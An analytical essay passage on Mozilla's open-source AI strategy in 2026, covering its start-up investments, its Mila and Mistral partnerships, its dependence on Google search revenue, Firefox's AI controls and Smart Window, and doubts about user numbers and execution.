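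The five founders' companies also have little in common technically, and several share Mozilla's values more than its technology. Jozu's tools for packaging and deploying AI models fit well into Krikorian's stack. Skej makes an assistant that schedules meetings, Germ Network makes an encrypted messenger, Koodos helps people collect and use data about themselves, and Trail helps companies govern their AI systems.

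### Stakes in start-ups

Mozilla Ventures provides most of the alliance's formal ties. If it had spread its original $35 million evenly over the 50 or so companies it has backed, each would have received about $700,000. Stakes of that size rarely let an investor tell a company what to do.

The fund tries to choose companies that already share its values. It formally applies the Mozilla Manifesto, the organisation's statement of principles, to each decision, and has developed "side letters", short agreements that accompany an investment and set out shared aims. Mozilla also uses the fund to spot new trends, talented people and possible partners.

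Four of its investments show how the companies could fit Krikorian's plan:

- Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models and datasets, serves the model and data layers. It is by far the most important of the four, because much of open AI already passes through it.
- Flower, with its software for federated training, belongs to the compute layer.
- Oumi makes open-source tools for training, tuning and testing models, which would help more people work on the model layer.
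- Trail makes software that helps companies document their AI systems and comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. It has no obvious place among Krikorian's four layers, but a bank or hospital may need something like it before it can use any of them.

Mozilla's ties to all four companies are investments, which give it a share in each company's success. They don't by themselves commit the companies to Mozilla's tools or to working with one another. Flower is closest to Mozilla's own work, because the 2025 strategy included joint experiments with it. According to The Logic (2026), the fund has also invested in Transformer Lab and Adaption, two start-ups with new approaches to generative AI.

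Investors' financial motives can also conflict with Surman's aim. A venture fund usually gets its money back when a company goes public or is bought, often by a technology giant. If Nvidia bought Flower at a high price, Mozilla Ventures would make a good return, but a dominant company would have absorbed another independent one. The double bottom line requires Mozilla to care about both results without setting which takes priority, and a small shareholder might not get to decide on a sale anyway.

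Members of the alliance can also compete with each other. When Mozilla moved Common Voice to its Data Collective, it stopped offering new copies through Hugging Face, a company it has invested in. Mozilla reasonably wanted to give contributors more control over their data, but developers then had to visit one more site, which is the sort of inconvenience the strategy is supposed to reduce.

### Grants and paid work

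The Mozilla Foundation's grants suit people whose work will never interest an investor. The foundation takes no shares in return, so recipients don't have to become profitable or find a buyer. For example, Mozilla has announced a first group for its "Democracy x AI" incubator, and in his post Krikorian promises grants to researchers and open-source projects.

Mozilla's Pioneers programme also pays potential allies to develop ideas and build products with Mozilla for a short time, and some may get permanent jobs. PC Gamer took the programme to be part of the rebel alliance, but it seems closer to recruitment.

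Krikorian has presented the investments and grants as part of one technical effort. The description of his talk for the Southern California Linux Expo, a conference for open-source developers, lists them beside Mozilla's own tools as ways to create a "LAMP stack for AI". His account would be more convincing if the companies and grantees had agreed on how their work should connect.

### A package from Montreal

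Mozilla's work with Mila comes closest to such an agreement. Mila is a Montreal AI research institute with a community of nearly 2,000 researchers and professionals. In March 2026 Mozilla announced their research partnership, its first with a major AI lab. Mozilla put an initial C$1 million into the first project, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*.

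That project includes private memory for AI agents, the part of the stack that Mozilla.ai's own tools cover least. If an office stores its agent's notes itself, in a format other models can use, it can switch models without starting again.

On 17 September Mozilla and Mila announced a much larger project, a free package that a small business, hospital, charity or government could install on machines of its choice. They want to "make owning your AI as easy as renting it", which would put into practice the argument Krikorian made in January. For example, a manufacturer could give its staff a private assistant that searches manuals and old project files, drafts reports and helps write code.

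The package has two parts. The first is an open standard made up of "interface contracts", exact rules for what each component accepts and returns. For example, a contract might require the search component to accept a question and the asker's identity, and to return only passages that the asker may read. The manufacturer could then replace its search program with a better one that follows the same rules, without changing the model. The second part is a "reference implementation", a complete working system that follows the standard, which organisations can install and developers can check their own components against.

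Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla contributes engineers and provided the first C$5 million. Hypertec, a Montreal company that sells computing infrastructure, is adding C$1 million in the first year to speed up Canadian installations on its own hardware. The Canadian government announced its support but did not publish an amount. *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the partners expect to publish working technical standards within six months, or by about the middle of March 2027.

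Mozilla's arrangement with Mila is closer to a research grant with joint engineering than to an investment, which is what Mozilla calls it, because Mila is a nonprofit and Mozilla can't buy shares in it. Hypertec's contribution is more commercial, because every installation on its hardware could bring the company a customer.

If one engineer costs C$200,000 a year, C$5 million pays for 25 engineers for a year. That is a sensible budget for connecting existing open programs and testing them together. It would cover only a small part of the cost of training a frontier model, so the package will depend on models released by others.

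The package also overlaps with Mozilla.ai's Choice-first Stack, which connects models, guardrails and tools for the same kind of user. The two could complement each other if they follow the same standard. Otherwise, Mozilla will have paid for two competing solutions to the fragmentation Krikorian complained about.

### Mistral in the browser

The day before the Mila announcement, Mozilla announced a partnership with Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The partnership is for Smart Window, an optional AI assistant for Firefox that is still in testing. The assistant appears beside a web page, answers questions about it and can use what the person has been browsing.

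Mozilla is adding Mistral Small 4 to the models that Smart Window users in the United States and Canada can choose, and is opening Smart Window to users in France, in French. Mistral writes in its announcement that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models", which makes its role sound larger than it is, since Firefox users can still choose other companies' models. Mistral expects Smart Window to reach Britain and Germany later in 2026.

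Mozilla's agreement with Mistral is a business deal that gives each side something it lacks. Mistral, which has mostly sold to companies, now reaches ordinary users. Mozilla gets a European model that handles several languages well, and becomes less dependent on American suppliers. Neither announcement gives a price or specifies who pays whom.

The deal gives people more choice without making them owners. Someone who uses Mistral Small 4 through Smart Window relies on an online service to run it, as they would with a closed model. Mistral's agreement to keep none of the data is valuable, but it is still a vendor's promise, and Krikorian wants privacy to come from a system's design. A skilled user could at least download an open-weight Mistral model and run it at home.

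Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, called the aim of offering an alternative to global monopolies "fair enough." While writing the piece, he tried Smart Window by asking who had written the page he was viewing, and it answered incorrectly. One mistake in a test version proves very little, but product quality matters if, as Krikorian argues, open systems win by being the better deal.

Mozilla describes other suppliers in similar terms. Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* introduces Exa, which sells search services for AI and will help power Smart Window, as a partner with the same "open, choice-first thinking". A company can believe in choice and also want Mozilla's business, so language like this doesn't distinguish an ally from a supplier.

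The browser is also open to the companies that the alliance opposes. In an interview for Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (2025), Mozilla promised that users could bring their own ChatGPT subscription, choose Mistral or pick an open-source model. That is good for users, and it makes the alliance's models one option among several in Firefox.

### The middle powers

By June 2026 Surman wanted governments in the alliance too. He published an appeal to "middle powers" on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable because of the US order. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan that have real influence but can't match the United States or China. Surman argued that they should form a coalition around open-source AI so that no single government could cut them off.

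Surman was building on a speech at Davos in which Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had urged middle powers to create an order that reflected their own values. Surman pointed out that Canada's new AI strategy gives priority to open source, that the European Union plans to favour it in public purchasing, and that Britain has announced a fund for people who build it. A year earlier, Mozilla had written that most governments didn't yet see open source as part of the answer to their worries about sovereignty. That had clearly changed, but the governments had plenty of reasons of their own, so Mozilla can't take much credit.

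Surman also cites an estimate that open-source technology has created $8.8 trillion in value and that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. The estimate covers ordinary software, so it is a good argument for sharing the programs that surround a model, but weaker evidence that sharing models would bring similar savings.

The economic case for a coalition is that its members avoid paying for the same work. Instead of ten countries each funding their own guardrails, search tools and security checks, each could pay for one component and publish it for all ten to use. However, a country that pays for nothing could use the components too, so every government has a reason to wait for others to pay. Surman doesn't propose a treaty, a common fund or any other way of dealing with this.

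Canada has gone furthest. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises "new alliances among like-minded countries" so that Canadians have a choice of AI tools. Mila said that Canada's commitment to open-source technology matched its own partnership with Mozilla. Speaking about Canada, Surman told The Logic that "we don't have to do it alone". The Logic also reports that Mozilla has started to map which layers of the open stack already exist and which need work. The map could help governments divide up the work.

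Apart from the Canadian project, Mozilla and these governments are connected by a shared aim, though their aims differ in places. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, supported the Mila project partly because he wants Canada to "build more of what we need here at home". That goal is compatible with both sharing software and favouring Canadian companies.

Surman wants AI that reflects voices outside Silicon Valley and China's AI labs, but Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, built the internal model it released in August 2026 on Qwen, a family of open models from China's Alibaba. A middle-power coalition could also build on Chinese models, but unless its members paid to train their own, it would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones.

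Mozilla is an American organisation, so the US government could in principle give it orders, as it did Anthropic. Mila's leadership of the Canadian project is therefore useful, because a Canadian institute can keep developing the published code whatever happens to Mozilla. Customers of a service that Mozilla hosts would have less protection.

### Is it an alliance?

| Ally | What it contributes | Tie with Mozilla |
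|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A site for sharing models, data and tools | Investment |
| Flower | Training across separate machines | Investment, with joint experiments planned |
| Oumi | Tools for training and testing models | Investment |
| Trail | Documentation and compliance | Investment |
| Foundation grantees | Research and public-interest projects | Grants |
| Mila | Research, the open standard and the package | Joint project, mostly with Mozilla's money so far |
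| Hypertec | Hardware and Canadian installations | Funding for the joint project, with a commercial interest |
| Mistral | A model for Smart Window | Business deal |
| Canada | Political backing for the Mila project | Government support |
| Other middle powers | Policies that favour open source | Shared aim |

Nearly all of these ties are bilateral, between Mozilla and one partner. When Google launched the Open Handset Alliance in 2007 to support Android, 34 companies joined, and members agreed not to sell phones with incompatible versions of it. Surman's allies have no such obligations to each other, so they are freer than Google's partners were, but nobody has to do anything for the alliance.

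The members don't yet have a technical standard of their own either. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, the standard that agent developers share most widely. The Mila project could give the members their own in 2027. If Mistral, Hugging Face or Oumi made their products follow it without being paid to, that would be a strong sign of a real alliance.

Flower, Oumi and Mozilla.ai all publish their code, and anybody can combine it. But Otari works just as well with OpenAI's models, so using it doesn't show whether a developer supports the alliance.

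The partners' statements show common interests more than a common identity. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the two companies "two open source advocates working together". Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, talked about keeping AI under local control, and Hypertec's Simon Ahdoot praised cooperation between government, research and Canadian industry. None of them mentioned rebels in these statements. The best evidence that others see a common cause is in The Logic's April article, where participants in Mozilla's alliance argue that Canada must back open source if it hopes to compete.

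Several allies also depend on the companies they are supposed to be challenging. Google, Amazon and Nvidia invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Microsoft has invested in Mistral and sells its models through its cloud. Mozilla gets most of its income from search deals, chiefly with Google, and described Google to Axios as a partner in "a complex relationship". A small company can hardly avoid this dependence, because the large technology companies own most of the computing power and reach most of the customers. But an ally forced to choose between Mozilla and Google or Microsoft would have a lot to lose by choosing Mozilla.

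Mozilla's work with Anthropic is the clearest case. Krikorian told Hendrix that he was "very grateful that Anthropic partnered with us" to find bugs in Firefox. In the same interview, he said that companies like Anthropic have incentives that don't match their users'. The two statements are compatible. Anthropic gave Mozilla help that no open model could have given at the time, and Mozilla would have served its users badly by refusing it.

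This is easier to reconcile with Krikorian's aims than with Surman's language. Krikorian wants frontier companies to continue to exist, and in January he wrote of public-benefit alternatives existing "alongside commercial ones". But in the 2025 strategy, Mozilla wanted open-source AI that "eventually wins against 'Big AI' players". On Krikorian's view, the allies have to be good enough that Anthropic's customers could leave, but they don't have to defeat Anthropic or stop working with it. A loose network might manage that even if its members kept taking Google's money.

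### What the critics think

Some critics doubt that Mozilla is rebelling. OMG! Ubuntu (2025), a site for Linux users, called Surman's November post part mission statement, part business pitch and part "survival plea". It mocked Mozilla for accusing big technology companies of filling the web with AI "slop" and then proposing to "hand out slop buckets so more can join in". It also objected that every Mozilla product would have to add money-making AI features.

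That last point is exaggerated. Mozilla's target is for each operating organisation to have at least one main AI product that advances the Manifesto, and for at least three organisations to earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources, whether or not the money comes from AI. Surman also promised that neither Firefox nor Thunderbird would force people to use AI. But the critics are right that Mozilla needs the money and that this gives it a second reason to embrace AI.

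Taggart Tech, a technology blog, found it hard to reconcile Mozilla's description of the current AI landscape as dangerous with its conclusion that it should pivot to AI. These positions conflict only for someone who thinks the danger comes from generative AI itself. Mozilla thinks much of it comes from who controls the technology, so building a version under different control is a logical response. That doesn't address objections to AI slop, though, since an open model can produce as much of it as a closed one.

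PC Gamer was more sympathetic, calling the alliance "a nice direction to go in, of course, if it's not all talk". But it worried about the argument that somebody ethical should build AI because it is coming anyway, citing OpenAI as an example of a technology company that argued this and then changed course.

OpenAI also began as a nonprofit with a public mission. It changed largely because it needed enormous sums from investors to train frontier models, and those investors expected a return. Mozilla is much less exposed to that pressure, because nonprofits own its companies and it isn't trying to train a frontier model. Its modest technical ambitions make the alliance weaker against Big AI, but they also make Mozilla less likely to change as OpenAI did.

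## Can Mozilla pay for the strategy and keep its users?

Mozilla has no outside shareholders to pay, but it still has to pay its engineers. Most of its money comes from search deals, which bring in revenue only while people use Firefox. The open AI strategy therefore depends on Firefox, which is not part of the strategy's five commitments.

### Reserves and spending

Mozilla has $1.4 billion in reserves and no plan to spend it all at once, although headlines in January 2026 reported that it was investing that sum in its "rebel alliance". It expected to spend about $650 million in 2026 across all its organisations, with roughly 80 percent (about $520 million) going to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird and 20 percent (about $130 million) to AI.

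Mozilla doesn't break down either sum, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to Firefox or to open-source AI. The $130 million has to cover AI features in Mozilla's own products as well as start-up investments, developer tools, grants, fellowships and community programmes. Part of that goes to Krikorian's stack, and even the full amount is less than a tenth of the figure in the headlines.

Mozilla has no debt, and its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020. An endowment meant to last often spends about 5 percent of its value a year. For Mozilla, that would be $70 million, a little over half the AI budget. Mozilla could also spend down its reserves, which would cover the AI budget of $130 million a year for more than ten years, even if they earned nothing.

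Mozilla's audited accounts for 2024 show about $565 million in revenue from customers. Its January report gives $658.5 million of "Firefox related income" for the same year, but that figure probably includes non-customer income such as investment returns. The audited figure is the better guide to what the business earns, and it is about $85 million less than Mozilla planned to spend in 2026. Mozilla has to cover the difference with growth, investment income or its reserves.

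By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised at least $90 billion, about 690 times Mozilla's AI budget for the year. In February, Anthropic announced another $30 billion and OpenAI another $110 billion, which together equaled a hundred times Mozilla's reserves.

Mozilla replies that its money is for "helping a whole ecosystem grow". This is a fair answer for the software around the models. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $130 million would pay for 520 of them for a year, which is plenty for writing gateways, guardrails and standards, but the models still have to come from others.

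### Google's money

In its June 2025 strategy, Mozilla said that the Corporation got about 85 percent of its revenue from search. Most of that comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. When someone searches from Firefox's address bar and clicks an ad in the results, Google earns money and passes a share to Mozilla.

Google also makes Gemini, one of the leading closed models, so Mozilla gets much of the money for its strategy from one of the companies it wants to counter. So far Google has had reason to keep paying because Firefox brings it searches, but a court could stop the payments even if Google wanted to continue them.

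In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside search results. A year later, he banned Google for six years from making exclusive distribution deals, but let it keep paying companies like Mozilla and Apple. Federal and state competition authorities have asked an appeals court to overturn that permission. In August 2026, Mozilla warned the court that without the payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

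Mozilla has an interest in making the danger sound severe, but it also cited its own research suggesting that revenue would fall sharply if Bing replaced Google as Firefox's default, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Mehta had similarly worried that distributors might end up offering Google for nothing or taking money from a search engine he considered worse.

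If search brings in 85 percent of $565 million, it is worth roughly $480 million a year. Losing half of that would cost Mozilla $240 million a year, nearly twice its AI budget. The reserves could cover the loss for almost six years, so Firefox wouldn't have to close immediately, but it's hard to see how Mozilla could also pay for an AI strategy.

Mozilla is in much the same position as the renters Krikorian worries about. It relies on one company for most of its income, and a dispute between that company and the government could change the terms.

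Search may shrink even if the appeal's outcome favors Mozilla. Mozilla wrote in the strategy that "search is collapsing as people turn to generative AI", and expected search advertising to decline sharply as a result. An AI assistant in Firefox could make this worse, because questions the assistant answers may never reach Google.

Mozilla has been adding search companies other than Google to Firefox. *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that Firefox 154 made Startpage, a privacy-focused search engine, a built-in option in those countries. Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons. A deal like this slightly reduces Mozilla's dependence on Google, but Mozilla still relies just as much on search revenue.

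### The double bottom line in numbers

Mozilla's double bottom line has targets attached. The 2025 strategy set these for 2028:

| Measure | Target | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Operating organisations with a flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto | All of them | 40% |
| Products and programmes that document how they advance the Manifesto | All of them | None |
| Community of developers, fellows and supporters | 10% growth a year | Not yet measured |
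| Revenue from sources other than search | 20% growth a year | About $90 million in 2025 |
| Organisations earning over $25 million a year from outside | At least three | One |
| Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org | 10% growth a year | $24 million in 2025 |

Mozilla treats the first and fourth rows as its double bottom line, and the fourth matters most to whether it can ever manage without Google. At 20 percent annual growth, $90 million becomes $108 million in 2026, $130 million in 2027 and $156 million in 2028.

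Non-search revenue of $156 million would be only about a third of what search brings in now. If search revenue stayed at $480 million, it would still make up about three-quarters of the combined total in 2028. Even if non-search revenue kept growing by 20 percent every year, it wouldn't catch up until about 2034. So Mozilla could hit its main financial target and still depend heavily on Google.

The target is more useful as a test of whether people will pay Mozilla for something new. Mozilla needs another $66 million a year by 2028. Raising all of it from $5-a-month subscriptions would take 1.1 million new subscribers.

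Mozilla does not appear to have published any 2026 figures against these targets, so outsiders can judge its progress only by the products it has put on sale. Besides Otari.ai, it launched Firefox Enterprise on 12 October. Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026) pitches it to institutions that are reconsidering who controls the technology they depend on. Mozilla also planned to release Thunderbird Pro, a secure email hosting service, in 2026. Both seem to suit Mozilla's reputation better than selling AI by the token, where it competes on price with much larger companies.

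Mozilla has changed the mission half of its double bottom line. In June 2025, every operating organisation was supposed to have a flagship AI product. By January 2026, after hearing from its users, Mozilla wanted all its products to offer "useful, trustworthy AI or 'no AI at all'".

### An off switch for AI

Some users were sceptical when Mozilla announced an optional "AI Window" for Firefox (later renamed Smart Window), according to eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback*. The reaction was stronger when Mozilla said Firefox would become an "AI browser". Hidde, a blogger who used to work at Mozilla, described "wide backlash" and admitted to sighing aloud at the announcement.

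Hidde had already moved to a fork of Firefox without AI (a separate version that other developers build from the same open code), but still found the features themselves "fairly sensible". Part of the objection was therefore to the AI label and what people associate with it, more than to anything a particular feature did, so a better translation tool won't win over somebody who feels that way.

Enzor-DeMeo, the Corporation's new chief executive, promised in December 2025 that users would be able to turn off all of Firefox's AI features, according to Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*. The switch arrived in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, Mozilla acknowledged that it had heard from many people "who want nothing to do with AI".

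The new panel in the desktop browser's settings covers five features: page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, summaries of linked pages, and a sidebar for chatbots such as Claude or ChatGPT. One switch, "Block AI enhancements", hides all five, any generative AI features Mozilla adds later, and pop-ups advertising these features. This choice stays in place after updates. Blocking a feature also deletes any AI model Firefox has downloaded to the computer for it.

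According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the switch doesn't turn off older kinds of machine learning that rank or classify things, and it can't stop an extension from using an outside AI service.

The switch that blocks Firefox's AI features is also off by default, so the features are visible at first. According to Mozilla's instructions, users have to turn the blocking on, although Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) reported that Firefox blocks the features until people opt in. Privacy Guides liked that the panel labels which features run on the user's device and which send data elsewhere.

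On Mozilla Connect, the company's forum, one user asked for AI to be off by default, with the release notes inviting people to turn it on. The request was reasonable, and Mozilla knows that defaults matter, since Google pays it hundreds of millions of dollars largely because most people keep the search engine they are given. But people who would benefit from translation might never find it if Firefox hid it. Showing the features and providing one reliable switch to turn them off is a defensible compromise, though it favours the outcome Mozilla wants.

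### One question in Smart Window

Smart Window has a stricter default. It stays off until a user opts in and signs in with a Mozilla account. Mozilla began rolling it out in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150.

New Smart Window users start by choosing a model. In the spring they had three options, which Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* labels "Fast" (Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), "Flexible" (Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B) and "Personalized" (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b). Mozilla added Mistral Small 4 in September. The labels can hide who made the model. A reviewer for It's FOSS chose "Personalized" without noticing that the model came from OpenAI, then went into the settings to change it.

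The reviewer also found that the boxes that let Smart Window learn from chats and from browsing elsewhere in Firefox were ticked by default. People who opt into the assistant therefore have to turn off personalisation if they don't want it.

Suppose a cyclist who has done this asks, "Which of the chains I looked at last week fits an 11-speed bike?" A small model on the cyclist's own computer classifies this as a question for the assistant rather than an ordinary web search, and routes it there. The assistant searches the titles and addresses in the browsing history, opens the likely pages in the background and copies the relevant parts into a prompt. The assistant may also add "Memories", which are guesses about the person's interests, such as that they own a road bike.

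Firefox sends all of this to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to the company running the chosen model. That company sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the cyclist's. If the model needs more information, Mozilla queries a search partner and adds the results. The answer comes with a list of the Memories used to produce it, and the cyclist can rerun the question without them.

According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, Mozilla works out the Memories on its own server by default, then stores them only on the user's device, where they expire unless later activity renews them. It never draws on private windows, doesn't train models on the conversations, and keeps no chat logs without permission. This is considerably better than an assistant that stores everything, but it still requires trust because the cyclist's question and parts of the pages they read pass through two companies'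 machines.

The first step also affects Mozilla's finances. Mozilla may earn money if the small model sends the question to a search engine, but has to pay for the answer if the question goes to the assistant.

If each question used 3,000 tokens at $0.40 per million, an answer would cost Mozilla about a tenth of a cent. If 20 million people, a tenth of Firefox's users, each asked five questions a day, the answers would cost $44 million a year, a third of Mozilla's AI budget. Costs on that scale would help explain why Smart Window has a daily limit.

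### Is a Smart Window user an owner?

Most users are still renters in the strategy's terms. Mozilla pays for their access, but it also sets the daily limit and states that it "may choose to remove models at any time".

The open-weight options are somewhat better, because a determined user could find Qwen3-235B at another host if Mozilla dropped it. But hardly anyone could run it at home, since its weights take about 118 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

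Smart Window users do have one route to ownership, which is to connect their own model. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains that this can be a remote service such as OpenRouter, in which case users are still renting, or a program running on their own computer. With a local model, prompts bypass Mozilla's server and needn't leave the machine. Mozilla warns that the assistant may not work as expected with a custom model, and a local one would have to be small. Still, by letting users replace the AI behind the browser's assistant, Mozilla is doing what Krikorian asks of the industry.

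Firefox's more modest AI features come closer to giving ordinary people ownership. Its translation tool downloads a small model and translates pages on the user's own computer, so people can read a medical letter or a bank statement without sending it to a server. They don't need an account, and Mozilla pays nothing extra for each additional page translated. Users don't have complete control, because Mozilla can replace the model in an update. But a feature like this fits Mozilla's budget and its argument against renting AI far better than Smart Window running on a hosted model.

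### Counting the users

Neither kind of feature will matter much if people stop using Firefox, and in June 2026 they appeared to be doing so. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) reported that the browser was losing millions of users a month, based on StatCounter's estimate that its share of desktop browsing had dropped from 5.88 percent in May 2025 to 3.79 percent in May 2026.

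However, a chart of Mozilla's own counts in *This Week in Data* (2026) is mostly flat from 2021 to 2026, at around 200 million monthly users on computers and phones combined. *A Browser’s Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) also gave about 200 million in July 2026. The 2025 strategy gives a lower number, 145 million, perhaps because it leaves out phones.

One Mozilla engineer suggested that StatCounter undercounts Firefox because ad blockers treat its counting script as a tracker. PiunikaWeb (2026) objected that people use ad blockers in other browsers too. Blocking would make Firefox's measured share too low every month, but the share would keep falling only if more and more Firefox users blocked the script.

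StatCounter's figures are hard to believe for another reason. A drop from 5.88 to 3.79 percent is a fall of 36 percent, which on a base of 145 million would mean losing about 52 million people within a year. Mozilla could hardly miss that in its own data. The share then apparently rose by about half in six months. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) puts it at 5.64 percent in November 2026, up from 4.26 percent a year earlier. Audiences this large rarely shrink and grow so fast, so much of the change probably comes from the measurement.

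Firefox has probably kept roughly the same number of users throughout the argument about AI. Some people may have left for forks such as Waterfox or Zen while others arrived, but there is no sign of the mass departure that critics predicted. There is also no sign that AI has attracted the new audience Mozilla needs. Mozilla calls growing Firefox its biggest priority, so five years without growth leaves it in a weak position.

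### A "mixed track record"

Besides money and users, Mozilla needs to be able to finish what it starts. In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla admitted to a "mixed track record" and then added the single word "Slow."

A recent example is Solo, a website builder that Mozilla launched in 2024. It used AI to generate pages for people with no technical skills. OpenNET's *Mozilla сворачивает проект Solo* (2026) reported on 14 November that Mozilla would shut Solo down on 30 November, and that about 54,000 people used it. They had to download their data and move their sites to another host. Mozilla had also closed Pocket in July 2025, eight years after buying it. Pocket was a popular service for saving articles to read later.

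Closing a product isn't always a failure of execution. Solo had few users by Mozilla's standards, and an organisation with $130 million for AI can't afford to keep funding every experiment. Mozilla can also move quickly, as it did when it delivered the AI off switch about ten weeks after promising it. But the bicycle-parts firm might well hesitate to build its chatbot on tools from a company with a record of closing products.

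Because the code is open, the firm could run the gateway itself if Mozilla shut down Otari.ai, though it would then have to maintain the code or find somebody who would. Solo's customers, whose websites ran on Mozilla's hosting, had to leave.
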